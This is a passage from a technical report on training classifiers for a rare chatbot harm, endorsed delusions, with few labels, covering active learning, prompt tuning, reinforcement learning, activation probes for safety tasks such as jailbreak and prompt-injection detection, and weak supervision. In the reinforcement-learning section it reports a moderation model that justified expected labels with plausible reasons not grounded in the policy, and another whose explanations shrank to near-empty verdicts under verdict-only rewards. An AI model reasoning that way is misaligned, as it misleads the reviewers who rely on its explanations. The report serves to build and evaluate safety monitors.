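| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model matched its earlier performance with far fewer labels, but that performance was poor, and barely better than chance on the harder task. The larger model improved by 55–65% but remained well short of the experts.

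The published experiments used about 400 and 250 training labels in place of 100,000, which are reductions of 250-fold and 400-fold. Counting the evaluation labels as well, the reductions are about 150-fold and 250-fold. These results do not support a 10,000-fold reduction. Krause and Chang attribute that larger reduction to bigger models in production, but they give no results for those models.

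It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing better examples. The crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41, so a model that copied the crowd perfectly would have scored no higher. The new method changed both the labellers and the selection, and raised the share of positives from about 5% to 40%. To separate these effects, Google would need to train one model on a few hundred expert labels for examples chosen some other way, and another on crowd labels for the curated examples.

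Label quality probably explains a good part of it. Krause and Chang say they need a kappa above 0.8 among experts to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Stretcu and colleagues kept the selection method fixed and changed the labellers. On the seven hardest concepts, 600 labels from the user who had defined the concept produced a better classifier than 3,000 from crowdworkers who had read that user's instructions. The user also labelled the test images, which biases the comparison in the user's favour, but a company that writes its own policy is in a similar position.

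The evaluation also favours the new method. The test items came from the same curated pool as the curated model's training items, so that model had trained on the same kind of borderline case, while the crowd-trained model had learned from a much less selective set. If the team split the labels item by item, one item in a confusable pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The test also doesn't show how the model would perform on ordinary advertisements, because it is made of confusable pairs, 40% of them positive.

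The harder task had only about 150 evaluation items. If the model flagged about as many items as the experts did, the 95% interval around its kappa of 0.38 would be roughly 0.23 to 0.53, with the crowd-trained model's score at the bottom of that range. On the easier task, with about 250 items, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.67, above the crowd-trained model's 0.36. So there is good evidence that the combined changes helped one model on the easier task, and suggestive evidence that they helped on the harder one.

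The required kappa of 0.8 would be very hard to meet for delusions. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies probably fell well short of it, and the nearest pairs with opposite labels would be harder to label than the average example. The company could still use the pairs to find gaps in its policy.

### When random choice does as well

Active learning has a mixed record when the goal isn't to find rare positives. *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024) compared four active learning rules for selecting examples with random sampling, across five datasets and seven kinds of classifier. Active learning did worse than random sampling in 51.8% of the comparisons. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and the classifier that worked best with active learning, it did worse in only 7.7%, but the average gain was about 1%.

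Discriminative active learning was the best rule in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech test but the worst in Ghose and Nguyen's experiments, where it did worse than random choice 70% of the time. The conditions differed a great deal. One of Ghose and Nguyen's datasets consists of news articles on four equally common topics, so a random sample already covers all four. A team can't tell in advance which rule will suit its data, and testing several would use up the labels it hoped to save.

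Filtering by topic before labelling may provide much of the benefit of active learning. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first used a language model to discard every comment that wasn't about immigration, which cut 277,902 comments to 25,974. GPT-5.2 then labelled 21.8% of the remaining comments as hostile. If the filter discarded few hostile comments, about 2% of the full collection was hostile, so filtering made hostile comments about eleven times as common. That increase is comparable to the gains OpenAI had from active learning.

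Within the filtered pool, none of four selection rules reliably beat random choice. Entropy came closest. With 530 human labels, it beat random sampling on all four classifiers the team trained, by 0.2 to 2.6 points of macro F1. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for unfiltered pools, where finding relevant comments is part of the task. The result suggests that a company that has already used a prompted model to flag likely delusions could reasonably choose the first few hundred messages to label at random from those flagged.

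Using a large model inside the selection rule has not clearly helped with text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, multiply the probabilities from a large pretrained model and a small classifier, and rescale the result:

p̄(y | x) = p_small(y | x) p_large(y | x) / Σ_y′ p_small(y′ | x) p_large(y′ | x)

People label only the messages for which this combined probability is uncertain, and the rest keep the large model's labels. The team reports that this saves more than half the labelling cost compared with the best existing rule. In nine of ten comparisons on unseen text, however, at least one existing rule was more accurate than this one.

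The advantage was mostly on images. In one test with 10% of the images labelled, the method was right on 80.4% of unseen images and the best existing rule on 72.9%. But the large model alone was right on 80.2%. On news articles, the large model alone was right only 27% of the time, and the combination did worse than simple uncertainty sampling. The method depends on a large model that is already good at the task, and a company can check whether its model is good enough with its first batch of labels.

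### Labels that outlast the model

Labels usually stay in use longer than the model that selected the examples. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles's early warning that a training set selected by a model is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it". A different model may be uncertain about different messages, in which case it learns from a sample that is neither representative nor suited to its weaknesses.

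Lowell and colleagues showed this with the models of 2018. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network, to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, using a tenth of the available data. Its accuracy was 84.1% when trained on sentences it had selected itself, 82.9% when trained on random sentences, and 82.7% when trained on sentences selected by either of two other models.

Labels transfer better between pretrained language models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested 72 combinations in which one model chose the examples and another learned from them. The second model did better than with random examples in 40 cases and worse in 17, with no clear difference in the other 15. When the team left the first 500 labels out of the comparison, the second model did worse in only 5. The risk is therefore concentrated in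 those first 500 labels, the range in which a company with a new harm would be working. Choosing by entropy produced 11 of the 17 worse results, and BADGE, a rule that combines uncertainty with diversity, produced 2.

The delusion detector would probably involve such a transfer, with a large prompted model choosing the messages and a smaller, cheaper one training on them. A mixture like OpenAI's reduces dependence on either model. Of the first 1,000 labels, the company might use 600 on messages the prompted model flagged, 200 on messages it scored just below the threshold, and 200 on random traffic. At a precision of 8%, the flagged messages would yield about 50 positives. The random ones would probably yield none, but they would give the classifier examples of ordinary conversations.

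## How few labels are enough to train a classifier?

The first 1,000 labels would give the company about 50 positives, which it needs for training, setting a threshold and testing. Researchers have reported good classifiers trained on 50 to 700 labelled examples. But their counts usually leave out the labels they used to choose settings, and many of their training sets were half positive. Building a set like that takes much more labelling when a harm is rare.

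### What training changes

A language model trained on much of the web already has internal features that distinguish insults from compliments and, to some extent, false claims from true ones. The labels are only needed to identify which of these features match the policy, whereas a classifier trained from scratch would also have to learn the features from them.

A small training set can work even when the classifier has far more weights than there are examples, but only if the model's features already separate positives from negatives well. A linear classifier with 8,192 weights can fit almost any labelling of 80 examples, including a random one, so perfect accuracy on the training set is little evidence that it will do well on new messages.

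The main methods differ in what they adjust:

- Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, often billions of them.
- Low-rank adapters freeze each large weight matrix W and learn a correction made from two thin matrices, so that the new matrix is W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.
- Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and learns a few input vectors, which sit in front of the text like extra words but need not correspond to any real word.
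- A probe leaves the model as it is and learns weights for its activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a text.

Reinforcement learning can adjust the same weights as supervised fine-tuning but uses the labels differently. Supervised fine-tuning makes the labelled verdict more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and training makes the answers whose verdict matches the label more probable.

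The evidence on training with few labels covers prompt tuning, reinforcement learning and probes. It doesn't isolate the effect of adapters, although they are common in practice.

### Eighty examples in 2023

Google researchers Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) made an early case for prompt tuning in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*. They trained only ten input vectors, or 81,920 numbers, for PaLM, a model with 62 billion parameters. They had noticed that full fine-tuning on small datasets can overfit, meaning that the model memorises the examples and does worse on new ones.

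One of the tests used sentences that crowdworkers had written to be offensive but that an existing classifier had judged safe. The table gives F1 scores for PaLM and T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters.

| Training | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 12 examples in the prompt | 0.67 | not reported |
| Prompt tuning on 80 examples | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Prompt tuning on 2,000 examples | 0.91 | 0.91 |

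BERT, a much smaller model, had scored 0.67 after fine-tuning on 24,000 examples. T5 failed with 80 examples because it mostly predicted the more common class, and it needed far more data to match PaLM.

Tuning PaLM on 80 examples scored higher than few-shot prompting on four of the five sets of offensive dialogue and slightly lower on the easiest (0.87 versus 0.89). On newspaper comments, it scored lower on two of seven attributes, by wider margins. For dismissive comments, AUROC was 0.74 after tuning and 0.81 with few-shot prompting.

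Mozes and colleagues also used 500 labelled examples beyond the 80 they trained on, for a total of 580. After each of 20 passes through the training data, they checked the model on these 500 and kept the best version. Half of the 80 training examples were positive. If the company found its 40 positives by labelling messages that a prompted model had flagged, at a precision of 8%, it would need to label about 500 messages. It would also have to search for positives to include in the 500 checking examples, because 500 random messages at a base rate of 0.1% would probably contain none.

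In *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that tuning on 50 examples of toxic and harmless comments clearly improved on a written prompt. Going from 50 to 5,000 examples brought only gradual gains. Keeping the written policy in the prompt during tuning helped a little even with 5,000 examples, raising AUROC from 0.938 to 0.951.

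Their study also shows a drawback of learning from labels. The researchers reread ten comments that human raters had marked as toxic and the prompted model had not, and concluded that the raters were wrong about six. After tuning, the model agreed with the raters more often, but it lost some distinctions it had previously drawn correctly. A set this small can tolerate few rating mistakes, but the person who wrote the policy can check all eighty labels in an afternoon.

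Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because current models follow a written policy much better than PaLM did. Tuning on 80 examples would probably add less today. A company should compare any tuned model with its best prompt before replacing the prompt.

### Rewarding the right verdict

In a more recent Meta study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on three unnamed moderation tasks from Meta's products. They used 661 examples for one task and 200 for another. The resulting classifiers often matched or beat the same model after supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples.

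Part of that advantage may come from the data. The small sets contained high-quality examples, sampled in the same way as the team's ground truth. If the tens of thousands of supervised examples were labelled less carefully or came from a different mix of content, the comparison changed the data as well as the method. Google's comparison of curated expert labels with crowd labels had the same weakness.

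For each training example, the model writes N answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict. In the simplest version, an answer gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward, R_i, with the others for the same example:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (sd(R) + ε)

A_i is the advantage, sd is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If six of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

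We can use one label to grade many different lines of reasoning. Liu and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more consistently give right answers it could already give some of the time. It may therefore do little for a kind of delusion that the model always misjudges. On one task, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy from 72% to 82%.

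Because training rewarded only the verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and eventually it gave an almost empty explanation followed by "True" or "False". Its rate of factual errors appeared to fall, but only because it was making fewer statements. When the team used supervised fine-tuning first, the reasoning stayed well organised, but the model often justified the expected label with plausible reasons that had no basis in the policy, which would mislead a reviewer who relied on them.

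The team countered this with four rewards of equal weight:

R_total = ¼ (R_accuracy + R_format + R_length + R_rubric)

The format reward checks that the answer has the required structure, and the length reward favours reasoning within a target range. For the rubric reward, another language model or a person checks whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly, for instance whether it compared the profile pictures properly when the task is to match two profiles.

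The table gives F1 on one task, with the paper's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rewards | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Also length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Also rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The rubric helped both models, but the intervals overlap and the size of the gain is uncertain. A rubric can also require more labels. On another task, people annotated the answers to the rubric's questions, so each example needed several judgments even though a headline count would include only one. For endorsed delusions, the rubric could cover whether the reasoning identified the claim, checked that the chatbot accepted it, and considered the possibility of fiction.

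Like other reasoning models, a classifier trained this way gives scores that cluster near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues had the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions about the evidence, then give a final verdict. On one task, recall at 90% precision was 0.59 with this format and 0.05 without it. Averaging the scores of four separately sampled answers gave a smaller gain, of about 0.05, on a different task.

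### Compute in place of labels

The number of answers per example greatly affected the score on one of Meta's tasks when the training examples were held fixed. The study does not specify the score, but it is probably recall at 90% precision, its usual measure.

| Answers per example | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

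Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to more reliable comparisons between answers. Sampling more answers may also help because more of the difficult examples contribute to training. Under the formula for the advantage, if every answer to an example gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the example has no effect. If the model judges a difficult message correctly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one answer is right is 34% with 8 answers and 96% with 64.

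Generating several answers per example uses a lot of compute. One pass through 661 examples takes about 5,300 answers at 8 per example and 42,300 at 64. But generating them is usually much cheaper and faster than recruiting experts, and a company can do it overnight.

The batch size, the number of samples the algorithm processes before it updates the model, mattered even more. Increasing it from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision on the first task from 0.18 to 0.81, and increasing it to 2,048 raised recall to 0.85. A team that tried only the small batch might have concluded that it needed more labels. But finding out which settings work requires a labelled validation set, and Liu and colleagues do not report the size of theirs, so their counts of 661 and 200 understate the number of labels they used.

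The team also tried to reduce the training set further, with a method called disagreement filtering. Qwen3 8B answered each of 677 examples six times, twice at each of three levels of randomness. If the six verdicts differed, the example counted as a disagreement. Otherwise it was easy if all six were right and hard if all six were wrong. The team then trained on different subsets:

| Training set | Stated size | F1 |
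|---|---|---|
| All examples | 677 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 |

The 61 disagreements produced as good a classifier as the full set. But the paper lists 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy examples, which add up to 703, not the 677 given for the full set. Subtracting 76 from 677 does leave 601, so there were either about 540 easy examples or only 35 disagreements. The paper also states that removing the hard examples consistently improves results, but F1 was 0.86 without them and 0.87 with them.

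Experts had already labelled all 677 examples in this experiment, so the filter saved compute but no labels. It could save labels, because finding disagreements requires only the model's answers. The company could run its model six times on a pool of unlabelled messages and have people label only those with mixed verdicts. This would be a form of uncertainty sampling, so it would skip messages that the model gets wrong every time. Meta's set had 76 of these, more than the number of disagreements. Some may have been labelling mistakes, as the paper's concern about noisy training signals implies. With a new harm, though, they could also be a form of the harm that the model doesn't recognise, so someone should read them before discarding them.

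### Learning curves for probes

The simplest probe takes the vector of activations, a, at the last token of a conversation and computes a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. If the company runs its own chatbot, the model has already computed the activations, so the probe can score every message with almost no extra computation. A company that rents a model through a commercial interface usually can't access its activations.

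The accuracy of a probe trained on a large benchmark is little guide to a new harm with few labels, so the useful evidence is how accuracy changes with the number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured this for 20 models and six tasks, with training sets of 32 to a million labels. Wei works at Anthropic. In the paper's sycophancy task, a user makes a claim about somebody, such as which military service he joined, and the assistant agrees. The example is positive if the claim is false. The table gives the number of labels needed with Qwen2.5 models and a probe that uses every layer and every token.

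| Task | AUROC 0.80, 72B model | AUROC 0.90, 72B model | AUROC 0.90, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 32 or fewer | 120 | 920 |
| Sycophancy | 280 | 780 | 3,000 |
| Prompt injection | 34 | 1,300 | 8,200 |
| False statements | 480 | 2,900 | not reached |
| Jailbreaks | 540 | 20,000 | not reached |
| Policy violations | 1,100 | 88,000 | 220,000 |

Larger models needed far fewer labels, although their probes have more weights to learn. Wu and Wei fitted a formula to these curves, in which the error E is 1 minus the AUROC:

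E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, E(N) is the lowest error that a model of that size can reach, and B is a constant for the task. For sycophancy, B is 1,326, and E(N) is about 0.02 for the 72B model and 0.05 for the 7B model. The company's 50 positives would make a balanced set of 100 labels, for which the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.69 with the 72B model. With 300 labels, it predicts 0.82 for the 72B model but only 0.67 for the 7B model. For this task, the formula is typically off by about 0.03 and at worst by 0.09.

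These tasks are deliberately difficult. The two examples in each pair share all their text except the words that decide the label, so a probe can't rely on vocabulary. Most publicly available safety datasets are easier. Wu and Wei checked 14 of them, and a probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels on seven. But a classifier that only counted words did better than chance on all 14, with scores from 0.70 to 1.00, so some of the strong results with few labels may depend on words that give away the label.

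The sycophancy task resembles detecting endorsed delusions, but the assistant agrees in both halves of every pair, so the probe only has to detect whether the claim is false. A delusion detector must also separate agreement from disagreement. However, a model is more likely to have learned that aircraft cannot steal thoughts than to have learned a stranger's military record, which could make delusions easier to detect. The company's own curve could therefore be better or worse than this one.

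With few labels, a simpler probe is the better choice. When detecting false statements with a 32B model, a probe that read only the last token beat the more complex one until there were about 9,100 labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that averaging activations over the whole text worked best on its smaller training sets, while probes that learn which tokens to weight needed more data.

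### Different kinds of the same harm

The number of labels needed also depends on how much the different kinds of a harm have in common. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models and tested them on conversations from other sources. The table gives the range of average AUROC across the four models that wrote the training data.

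| What the probe detects | 80 examples | 590 examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Replies that could harm a person | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 |

When Checkervarty instead trained the probes on 80 examples from the test sources, they scored 0.06, 0.02 and 0.18 below their best, respectively. Instruction following again needed the most data.

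Within a single kind of conversation, the three concepts needed similar amounts of data. Half of the possible improvement took roughly 7 to 17 examples of that kind. The concepts differed in transfer. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation also worked on the others, while a probe that had learned to spot unjustified refusals was much less useful for spotting replies that contradicted a document. Checkervarty gives a rule of thumb for how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a single kind:

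R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others. If transfer is perfect, T and R are both 1. If there is no transfer, T is 0.5 and R equals K.

Suppose the company divides delusions into four kinds: scientific breakthroughs, persecution, messages from the dead and sentient chatbots. If T were 0.8, R would be 2.2, and at 12 examples per kind, half of the improvement would take about 26 examples. Reaching 90% of it could take nine times as many, or about 240, if the curve has the same simple shape as Wu and Wei's. The rule was within a factor of two on most of the test sets, so it is accurate enough to distinguish a need for 100 labels from a need for 1,000. In the hate speech experiment, a classifier that started from abuse of one religion missed nearly all the abuse of others. This suggests that the company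 should measure T before assuming that examples of scientific breakthroughs will help with persecution.

Here too, the headline numbers leave out some labels. Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 further labeled examples per concept to decide when to stop training. The high-stakes probes, which seemed to need only 80 examples, used 1,908 more for this purpose.

### Ten positives and thousands of negatives

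Most of these studies use equal numbers of positives and negatives, but a company building a classifier for a rare harm has almost unlimited negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negatives help. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positives with either the same number of negatives or many more, which meant 1,750 for spam emails and 340 for a test of whether a model lies under pressure about something it knows. They gave the positives extra weight in training so that the negatives would not dominate.

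Using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. The main results used no validation set, because a team with three positives can't spare any for validation. The label count is therefore more complete than in the other studies. But the averages cover the five best-scoring kinds of probe, which a team without test labels could not identify.

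The company could treat 1,750 random messages as negatives without reading them. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about two would be mislabeled. But few of them would be replies that dispute a delusion, so people would still need to label some replies of that kind.

The extra negatives may not help on unfamiliar data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, adding negatives to 1 to 10 positives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at the 1% false-positive rate by 3 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell.

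### From training data to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues ran the most detailed test of probes on unfamiliar data. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations with serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training data, and the test data came from six other sources, including medical notes and real chatbot conversations. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of prompted or fine-tuned medium-sized models.

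Probes would perform less well in use than that figure suggests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about 4% of the cases the probe flagged would be high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes uncertain cases to a classifier that takes more.

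Probes improved after further training on 32 labelled examples, half of them positive, from the source they were tested on. With more such examples, they outperformed the best prompted model. Probes trained only on a few examples from that source did much worse, so the original training data still mattered. The 32-label result is therefore evidence about adapting an existing probe, and a company facing a new harm would first have to build one.

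The probe also reacted to particular words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a request for advice on "responsible money laundering". A delusion probe might learn to flag "quantum" or "chosen one", and a test set drawn from the same few conversations as the training set would not reveal the mistake. The company could check for it by scoring matched pairs of replies.

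## Can several unreliable rules stand in for human labels?

To use weak supervision, the company would write a dozen rough tests for endorsed delusions, run them over many unlabelled messages, and use the pattern of results to estimate which messages are positive. It would then train a classifier on those estimates.

Combining unreliable rules works best when the rules make unrelated mistakes and positives are fairly common. Neither may be true for a new harm in chatbot traffic, and a strong model given the whole policy is now hard to outperform.

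### Rules that vote

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, set out the approach in its current form. People write labelling functions, which are small programs that look at an example and vote positive, vote negative or abstain. A labelling function can be wrong fairly often and abstain on most examples. For endorsed delusions, the company might write these:

| Source | Condition | Vote if true (otherwise abstain) |
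|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The reply contains "you have been chosen" | Positive |
| User reports | A relative complained that the chatbot encouraged a false belief | Positive |
| Existing classifier | The company's sycophancy classifier gives the reply a very low score | Negative |
| Prompted question | A language model says the conversation is part of a story | Negative |

The last rule would be wrong about the screenplay heroine, which is acceptable if it is right about most other fiction.

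A label model estimates how accurate each rule is and combines the rules' votes on each message into a probability that the message is positive. The team then trains an ordinary classifier on these probabilities, so a message with a probability of 0.8 counts mostly as a positive.

The classifier can learn to handle messages that no rule covers. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes the first complete system of this kind. One task was to find sentences in medical papers that link a chemical to a disease. None of the 33 rules covered a sentence about muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium, but the neural network trained on the rules' output classified it correctly. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by hand labelling. The system still needs a small labelled set for developing the rules and another for testing.

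### Estimating accuracy without true labels

The label model can estimate a rule's accuracy without knowing any correct answers because rules that are usually right must usually agree with one another. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

Let y be the true label, +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative, and let v_i be the vote of rule i. Suppose the rule is right with probability p_i, on positives and negatives alike. The average of v_i y is then

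a_i = p_i − (1 − p_i) = 2p_i − 1

A perfect rule has an a of 1, and a coin toss has an a of 0. Nobody can observe v_i y, because y is unknown. But y² is always 1, so v_i v_j equals (v_i y)(v_j y). If the two rules make independent mistakes, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E_ij = average of v_i v_j = a_i a_j

The team can calculate E_ij from the votes alone, as the share of messages on which the rules agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three rules give three equations, which solve to

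a_1 = √(E_12 E_13 / E_23)

If the three rules are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, their values of a (twice the accuracy minus 1) are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The pairwise products estimated from the votes will be 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The first rule's a is then √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Three rules that were usually wrong could produce the same products, so the method depends on the rules being better than chance on average.

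It also needs a lot of unlabelled data. With 1,000 messages, sampling error could put E_23 anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.14. The estimate for the first rule would then range from 80% to an impossible figure above 100%. With 100,000 messages, the range narrows to about 89–92%.

### Combining the votes when positives are rare

Suppose the 90% rule votes positive and the other two vote negative. A majority vote would label the message negative. The label model instead multiplies the odds:

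odds = prior odds × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) = prior odds × 2.57

If half of all messages are positive, the probability is 72%, and the one good rule outweighs the two poor ones. If only 1% are positive, it falls to about 2.5%. Even when all three rules vote positive, the probability is only 24% at a base rate of 1% and 3% at 0.1%.

The result depends on a base rate that the company does not know. The model in *Data Programming* assumes, for simplicity, that half the examples are positive, while Fu and colleagues have the user supply the base rate. If the company guessed 1% when the truth was 0.1%, most of its probabilities for doubtful messages would be nearly ten times too high.

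Even when positives are rare, two imprecise rules can together produce good training labels if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each rule has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, each has a precision of only 8%. If both flag a message and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that it is positive is 89%. If the second rule flags 10% of the first rule's false positives instead of 1%, the chance falls to 45%. If the second rule merely repeats the first, the chance is still 8%.

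The accuracy estimates are also unreliable when the harm is rare. At this base rate, a rule that always votes negative is 99.9% accurate. Three such rules always agree, so the formula gives each a perfect score even though none can find a positive. Rules that only vote positive or abstain also agree whenever they vote on the same example, however inaccurate they are. The label model needs separate error rates for positives and negatives, and with a rare harm it has few positives to estimate them from.

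The company could apply the rules only to messages that a prompted model has already flagged. If 8% of the flagged messages are positive, one that gets three positive votes from the original rules would have a 73% probability of being positive. This works only if the rules add information that the prompted model did not use.

Weighting rules by their accuracy often changes few labels compared with a simple majority vote. In five applications of Snorkel, examples received between 1.2 and 2.3 votes on average, and weighting improved the labels by 0.1 to 7 percentage points over a majority vote.

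### Asking a model several questions

Rules written in code miss paraphrases. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) wrote their rules, called labelling functions, as questions for a language model. A program that searched YouTube comments for variations of "check out" had a precision of 100% and a recall of 45% for spam. When the team asked a model whether each comment contained those words, precision was 76% and recall 58%, because the model also accepted phrases with a similar meaning.

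The researchers translated existing sets of rules into 9 to 73 questions per task. The table shows results for T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, measured by accuracy for YouTube and F1 for the other two tasks.

| Task | Share positive | One direct question, no training | Classifier trained on one question | Classifier trained on several questions | Classifier trained on rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
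| YouTube spam | 49% | 55.6 | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Text-message spam | 13% | 34.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Married couples in news | 7% | 63.0 | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

Smith and colleagues emphasise the gain from training on several questions instead of one. That gain is convincing for YouTube, but on text messages most of the improvement came from training a classifier on a single question, which raised F1 from 34 to 83. On married couples, the direct question without any training did as well as the classifier trained on several questions. The classifier trained on the direct question's answers scored 41.5 on average, but its results varied widely between training runs, so it was a weak baseline. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 all did worse on this task with several questions than with one.

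The direct questions were also very brief, such as "Is the following comment spam?", with no definition of spam. A current model given a full policy would be a much stronger baseline. All four authors worked for or advised Snorkel AI, a company named after the system.

Asking more questions also costs more. Labelling 4,571 text messages with 73 questions each took 333,683 model calls. The team estimated that this would cost $729 with the largest GPT-3 model, compared with about $8 for one question per message, so they left that model out.

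Splitting a policy into questions can still help current models, as it did for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the company should then combine the answers using the policy's logic. If a label model treated the answers about delusion, endorsement and fiction as three votes, the first two could override the answer that the conversation is fiction.

### Rules written by a model

A model can also write the rules. In *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, Guan, Chen and Koudas (2023) gave GPT-3.5 fifty unlabelled examples per run, one at a time. For each example, the model returned a label and the keywords or text patterns that supported that label. The system then discarded invalid rules, near-duplicates, and rules that were right less than 60% of the time on a labelled validation set.

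Ten of the twelve datasets came with rules written by experts. On four of those ten, classifiers trained on rules the model wrote with basic prompting did better than those trained on the experts' rules. The model did well on film reviews and YouTube spam, but poorly where the task required specialist knowledge. On links between chemicals and diseases, its rules gave an F1 of 16, compared with 55 for the experts' rules.

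Even with automatic rules, the researchers used validation sets of between 120 and 12,000 labels. When they removed the accuracy check, which used only 120 labels for YouTube spam, accuracy on that task fell from 88% to 80%. A company could label 120 examples, although it would need to search for the positives.

The model rarely wrote rules for negatives when a negative was just the absence of something. On two datasets, Guan and colleagues therefore treated every example that no rule covered as a negative. For a rare harm, that default label would nearly always be correct, but it would also train the classifier to treat any kind of delusion missing from the rules as harmless. Keyword rules can also build prejudice into the labels, for instance by flagging the vocabulary of a particular religion.

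The strongest evidence against this approach comes from the same study. GPT-4 labelled each example as it wrote rules for it. On all eight datasets where the measures are comparable, those labels were 7 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the classifier trained on the rules. These gaps are only approximate, because GPT-4 labelled just fifty examples per run and the final classifier was simple. Guan and colleagues justify the rules mainly by the cost of asking a model about every example. That cost matters when classifying millions of messages, but much less when labelling the few thousand that a training set needs.

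### Rules that share mistakes

The main objection to using prompts as labelling functions is that they all use the same model, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one rule is right 90% of the time, and two prompts are right 70% of the time but always give the same answer. The products are then 0.32 for the rule with each prompt and 1 for the two prompts together. From these, the formula estimates an accuracy of 66% for the rule and 100% for each prompt.

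The Snorkel paper gives a more extreme case in which five rules are right 99% of the time and make independent errors, while five others are no better than chance but always give the same label as each other. A label model that assumes all ten rules are independent estimates that the accurate rules are right 50% of the time and the others 100%.

How strongly models' mistakes overlap is an empirical question. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested it by asking models to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

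n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.21, n_eff is about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 5. The table gives results for 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies.

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote | n_eff |
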